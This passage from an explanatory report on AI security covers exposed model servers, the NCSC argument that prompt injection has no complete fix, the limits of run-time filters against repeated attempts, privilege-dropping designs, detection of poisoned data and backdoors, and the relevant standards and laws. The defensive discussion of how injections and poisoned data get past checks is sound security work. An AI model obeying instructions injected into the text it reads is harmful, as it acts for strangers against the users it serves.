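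A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can use its computing power and, through the same interface, download, create, copy and delete models. They could therefore replace the model that the owner verified. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that criminals look for open servers, based on a decoy run by the security firm Symantec.

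A more recent count covers much more than model servers. The scanning company Censys found 267,915 addresses running any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up 63 percent from 164,088 the previous October, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The largest group, 113,926, ran n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the credentials for them. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1 percent ran one with at least one critical flaw. But Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, cautions that the count doesn't establish whether an attacker could exploit these systems.

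### Why prompt injection can't be fixed earlier

Suppose the shop's assistant has a key-protected endpoint, a reviewed prompt and signed weights. A customer forwards it a supplier's email containing an instruction to do something the customer never asked for. The attack is in text the model is supposed to read, so it requires no tampering with the model or its training data.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. A carelessly written website builds an instruction by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database carry it out. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the instruction with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text only as a value to fill the blank.

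Language models have no such blank. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the difference. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put labels around the email, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence.

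David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

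His argument is about how current models work and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. Before release, developers can make injection less likely by training a model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything that resembles an instruction in a document, and red teams can look for cases where this fails. Such training doesn't eliminate prompt injection the way a parameterised query eliminates SQL injection.

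### What a filter adds

A run-time filter checks text entering or leaving the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. David C warns against filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword a request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that most of the published defences it tested failed against attacks adapted to them.

Even a good filter gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose it stops 99 percent of attempts and that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

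1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

An attacker who learns from each failure will usually do better than this. But failures also leave a pattern, and if the operator notices it and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance of a success falls to about 18 percent. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its use of tools. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. Logs of full inputs and outputs contain customers' private messages, so the operator has to protect the logs too.

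### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

The more dependable defences assume that some injections will succeed and use ordinary code to limit their effects. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes architectures for different uses.

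He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An email assistant could apply the rule like this:

| Text the model has read | What the surrounding program still allows |
|---|---|
| Only the user's own request | Search the mailbox, send messages and change the calendar |
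| A message from a colleague | Draft a reply and look at the calendar they share |
| A message from a stranger | Show the user a summary |

The application has to track where text came from. If the assistant summarises a stranger's message and passes the summary to a second model that can send email, an instruction in the message may end up in the summary, so the second model needs the same restrictions as the first. Checking permissions during retrieval also helps, because it limits which documents an injected instruction can reach.

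These restrictions make the assistant less useful. It can't accept a stranger's invitation and update the calendar by itself, because that means acting on a stranger's text. The program could ask the user to confirm the date first, though people who see dozens of such requests a day may stop reading them. These designs can reliably block particular actions, but they can't make the model's answers trustworthy, because a stranger can still influence the summary and mislead the user even when the model uses no tools.

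### Objections from software practice

Software teams have shifted security left for more than a decade, and their complaints about it apply to language models too. One complaint is that it gives developers extra work they don't have the time or training to do. This problem is more serious for models because, as OpenSSF observes, data scientists know less about security than software developers do.

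Defenders of left shift can reply that Larry Smith's original version moved the testers themselves rather than handing their work to developers. A company that only sends its developers a longer checklist isn't following that version. Still, critics are right that burdensome controls don't last. LiteLLM relaxed its one-laptop rule for releases in the same week as the October attack.

Another complaint is that early checks produce alerts nobody reads. Suppose a scanner examines 10,000 packages, of which ten are malicious. It catches nine and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, or about 200. Only roughly 4 percent of its alerts are then correct, and an engineer may stop reading them after a few dozen false alarms.

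It is best to prefer checks that give a plain yes or no, such as whether the right developer signed a file or whether its format is on the approved list. A machine can block files that fail without human review. These checks can also be wrong, as digest checks are with resized images. A scanner that only flags possible problems is useless unless someone has time to investigate them. Filters on a running model have the same problem, so moving the checks later would not solve it.

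Critics also say left shift gives managers an excuse to neglect monitoring. This is unfair to the definition, since Gartner's account of DevSecOps includes continuous monitoring. RAND also treats run-time monitoring as a separate family of controls, the only one of its 15 that appears in neither the design nor the development phase.

In practice, the critics have a point, because a company that has paid for signatures, scans and audits may believe it has finished, and early checks can't show what happens after release. Users noticed Grok's strange answers in May 2025, and no check on the finished package could have detected the scripts that stole LiteLLM's credentials before the October release. Companies should therefore budget for monitoring from the start rather than fund it with whatever remains after the early checks.

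### Building safeguards into shared platforms

Some engineers instead propose "shifting down", which means building safeguards into the platforms that many teams share. If the platform requires a key for every endpoint, developers get authentication without having to remember to add it. This addresses the complaint about workload better than training courses do, because one specialist team does the work for everyone.

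Xu and colleagues' findings support security left shift, though they don't use the phrase. They tracked server addresses running versions of Ollama that predated the fixes for five known flaws. By the end of the study, at most 2.9 percent of these addresses had been upgraded, while 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. New addresses replaced them, mostly running newer software. For one flaw, which let attackers bypass authentication, the share of servers without the fix fell from 61 to 41 percent in two months, although very few owners had installed it.

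A campaign to warn every owner would therefore reach many servers that are about to disappear and miss those that appear afterwards. A safer default would apply to new installations without anyone having to act. It would miss some, because for each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared running versions older than the fix. Xu and colleagues also suggest that hosting companies look for open Ollama servers and notify the customers running them. The ten largest providers accounted for 46.7 percent of all observations, counting each address once for every day it was open, so a few companies could address almost half of the exposure.

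Shared platforms also spread mistakes, and attackers can turn a shared safeguard against its users, as they did with Trivy. A platform team can't make every decision. It can require the shop to list its assistant's tools, but only the shop knows whether €50 is a sensible refund limit. Defaults work best for decisions that hardly differ between customers, such as refusing requests without a key.

### The earliest stage for each attack

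In the table below, prevention means stopping an attack from succeeding, detection means noticing it, and containment means limiting the damage if it succeeds. Each cell gives the earliest stage at which a team can do something useful, though acting only at that stage is seldom enough. For example, a data audit can detect poisoned data before training, but it will probably miss a small attack.

A developer cannot take back stolen weights, but can limit in advance what a thief can do with them by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The same filtering gives some protection against an authorised user who asks the model for harmful help. It works only for knowledge that the developer can remove without making the model much less useful. For example, filtering cannot remove the writing skill a fraudster needs for well-written emails, because honest customers need the same skill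 for legitimate purposes.

| Attack | Earliest prevention | Earliest detection | Earliest containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Data collection: choose sources and quarantine new text | Data collection: audit samples and compare versions | Training: return to a checkpoint from before the poison |
| Tampered checkpoint | Training: restrict who can write to it | Training: compare digests before each use | Packaging: quarantine it at the admission gate |
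| Stolen weights | Training: require two people to approve access | Training: watch for unusual transfers | Data collection: leave out dangerous material |
| Prompt injection | Application design: keep risky tools away from outside text, which blocks some actions but not the injection itself | Operation: watch inputs and failed tool calls | Application design: limit permissions and require approval for serious actions |
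| Misuse by an authorised user | Data collection: leave out dangerous material, where possible | Operation: look for patterns in requests | Release configuration: set limits for each account and prepare to suspend it |

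## What standards and laws require at each stage

Most official documents on early-stage security for developers are voluntary. A law binds everyone it covers, and regulators can punish those who break it. A standard usually binds only companies that have agreed to follow it, for example in a contract, and guidance is just advice. Within a standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim compliance, and "should" marks a recommendation.

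### Standards from the United States and Europe

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published something close to an official manual for shifting left. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds AI tasks to NIST's existing framework for secure software and gives each task a priority. It covers data sourcing, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but not deployment or operation.

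One high-priority task is to "Analyze data for signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering before using it". An auditor could inspect the scan results and compare digests to confirm that the developer trained on the version it had scanned. A medium-priority task is to set up tools to produce such evidence automatically, including attestations of where a dataset came from.

Some of the priorities look too low. Publishing digests or signatures for a model is only a medium priority, and safe file formats appear only as a suggestion under a low-priority task, despite the danger of pickle files. The advice on access control is stricter. Developers should track models trained on sensitive data and consider limiting each one to people who may already see that data. In the company with three departments, this would keep salespeople from using a model fine-tuned on personnel files.

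Booth and colleagues stress that each organisation should choose tasks according to its own risks and costs, rather than treat their document as a checklist. Organisations outside government use it voluntarily. NIST wrote it to carry out President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A customer can still make the tasks binding with a contract that states who does each one and how they will prove it.

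The European standards organisation ETSI has a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). Four of its 13 principles concern design and five concern development, so nine apply before deployment. The preceding specification, which ETSI announced in April 2025, divided its 13 principles into 72 smaller ones that a company could track (ETSI, 2025).

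Principle 8 of the European standard is "Document data, models and prompts". An auditor could compare a live system prompt with the documented one, and this comparison would have exposed the unreviewed change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. A separate ETSI specification explains how to assess whether a system meets the standard.

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. These steps don't make the standard law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports, so following it doesn't appear to give a company an automatic presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act.

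### Advice from the security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners issued *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting training data. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it covers the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. The magazine lists "Verify and maintain data integrity" as one of the guide's ten steps. To check this, an auditor could recompute the digests of stored datasets and compare them with those recorded at approval. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports that the guide also recommends digital signatures on trusted revisions, which would let the auditor check who approved each change.

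The guide has little force. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it, which is a weaker request than asking them to follow it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published separate guidance on the AI supply chain that October. Agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, co-signed a revised version in March 2026. The revised text, available as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, tells organisations to "quarantine and test externally sourced data before incorporating it into their internal systems". MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists this among the main additions. An auditor could look for isolated storage, test results and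 a log showing that each dataset passed its tests before it left quarantine.

The agencies favour early action on data, where they consider prevention often more effective than detection. They give no measurements, but the difficulty of finding 250 poisoned documents among a billion supports their view. They also suggest pruning or fine-tuning a model obtained from someone else to disrupt some malicious changes. In *Sleeper Agents*, however, ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoors in place, so that advice calls for caution. As with the NIST document, each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

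### China's standard for training data

China's GB/T 45652-2025, a national standard for the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that it is recommended, not compulsory. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and it specifies what an assessor should inspect in much more detail than the Western documents do.

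Providers must record the source of all outside pre-training data. For web pages, this means the URL. For datasets from other organisations, it means the dataset's name, the supplier and the contract or licence. An assessor draws at least 1,000 samples for each type of source and checks that each one carries this information. If a supplier of web data turned out to have used an expired domain, these records would help the developer find and remove everything collected from that address.

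The standard is much weaker on poisoning. It describes attacks that degrade a whole model and attacks that cause errors the attacker chooses, and it says that providers should look for poisoned data and repair or remove it. But the assessment rules make this check optional, so a provider can pass without doing it.

The compulsory content checks look for illegal or harmful material. In one of them, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be free of such risks. If 250 documents in a billion contain a backdoor, the chance that the sample includes even one is about

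4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

An automated check covers at least 10 percent of the data, so it would include about 25 of the poisoned documents. However, keyword lists and classifiers built to find prohibited content would be unlikely to flag a trigger followed by gibberish.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 10, which is mainly about quality and fairness, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data, including its origin, errors and possible biases. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against attackers who poison training data or tamper with pre-trained components.

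The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, also have to test them against attacks and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure.

The July 2025 code of practice partly clarifies what "adequate" means. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter set a goal that states which attackers their protections should stop, much as RAND's security levels do. The code also lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them and checking training data for tampering. An auditor could compare the register with the devices on the company's network. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with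 the Act in other ways.

In the table, the entries from NIST and the security agencies are recommendations, while the EU column lists legal duties. The ETSI entries follow the titles of ETSI's principles.

| Stage | NIST SP 800-218A | ETSI EN 304 223 | NSA data guide | Supply-chain guidance | GB/T 45652-2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Check for poisoning and track provenance | Document data | Use reliable sources and verify integrity | Quarantine and test outside data | Record each source | Manage data origin and quality (high-risk) |
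| Training | Restrict access to weights | Protect assets | Control access to data | Use adversarial training | Separate and label each batch of data | Protect the model and its hardware (systemic risk) |
| Code and tools | Review code and check outside components | Secure the infrastructure and supply chain | Use trusted infrastructure | Verify and scan software | Secure the data-processing tools | Guard against tampered components (high-risk) |
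| Packaging and release | Provide digests or signatures | Test and evaluate | None | Use safe file formats and a register of approved models | None | Complete the technical documentation |
| Operation | Monitor for flaws and plan rollbacks | Update and monitor | Watch for data drift | Monitor inputs and outputs | None | Keep logs (high-risk) and report serious incidents |
| Retirement | Set criteria for when to stop using a model | Dispose of data and models properly | Delete data securely | None | Delete personal data on request | None on disposal |

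### Do the rules demand evidence too late?

Batzolis and colleagues argue that governance checks come too late in the pipeline. They listed provisions from the AI Act, NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which companies can be certified. They assigned each provision to the stage where it seemed most relevant, then separated provisions that shape decisions, such as which data to use, from those that require evidence, such as logs and reports.

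The researchers left out three categories, including ethics, that apply throughout a model's life. Of the 33 remaining provisions, they placed 11 at the data and model stages and classed 10 of those as provisions that shape decisions. They placed the other 22 at later stages and classed them all as demanding evidence. They conclude that a company could meet every later requirement even if nobody had verified its early choices about data and training.

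The researchers call the mapping interpretive and accept that others might place some provisions at neighbouring stages. They also describe the Act's rules for general-purpose models as requiring evidence, but they count two of these, on training summaries and adversarial testing, among the 11 early provisions. By that description, at most nine of the 11 can shape decisions.

The totals also depend on how one counts the several table entries that cover a range, such as "Arts. 16–17". Counting each range as one provision gives 10 early and 22 late provisions, while counting each article or section separately gives 11 and 24. Neither method gives 11 and 22. The table is also only an excerpt from the full mapping, and it omits Article 15, the part of the Act that names data poisoning.

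The pattern may partly reflect the choice of frameworks. The count excludes NIST's secure-development document, which calls for attestations about training datasets, and the Chinese standard, which requires assessors to check the source of individual training samples. Both require evidence at the data stage. The three chosen frameworks require most of their paperwork late in the lifecycle, but AI governance as a whole may not.

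### Is early enforcement really absent?

The AI Act provides for enforcement at the data and model stages, although Batzolis and colleagues say it is absent there. Article 16 makes providers responsible for ensuring that their high-risk systems meet the requirements of Articles 10 and 15. Under Article 99, breaching Article 16 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The maximum fine is the same for badly managed training data as for missing paperwork at release.

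Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same limits, including for breaches of Article 55. A company that poorly protects the weights of a systemic-risk model could therefore be fined.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until the rules apply, regulators can't fine anyone under the Act for breaching Article 10 or 15. For general-purpose models, the Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026.

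Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance before release. The Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and can evaluate it under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. But nobody outside the company has to approve the training data before training begins. Batzolis and colleagues point out that no outside body checks the data team's records when that team hands a dataset to the model team. If those records are incomplete, later testing may not make up for the gaps.

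### How many developers comply?

The NIST document, the supply-chain guidance and the Chinese standard give no figures for how many developers follow them. They are voluntary, so developers don't have to disclose whether they comply. The Chinese standard allows providers to assess themselves without publishing the result.

There is some evidence about signing and provenance. Batzolis and colleagues say that many models circulate without any way to verify their integrity, but they don't give a count. Liu and Tsai found incomplete records in all 198 quantized-model repositories they examined. Third parties publish many of these repositories, however, so the finding is weak evidence about record-keeping at the companies that train the models.

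The first companies to sign the code of practice, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is a public promise and doesn't show whether a company has carried out the measures.

Outsiders could count signed models on a public hub fairly easily, but provenance records and access logs usually stay inside the company. A customer needs audit rights to see them, and the supply-chain guidance suggests including those rights in the contract.
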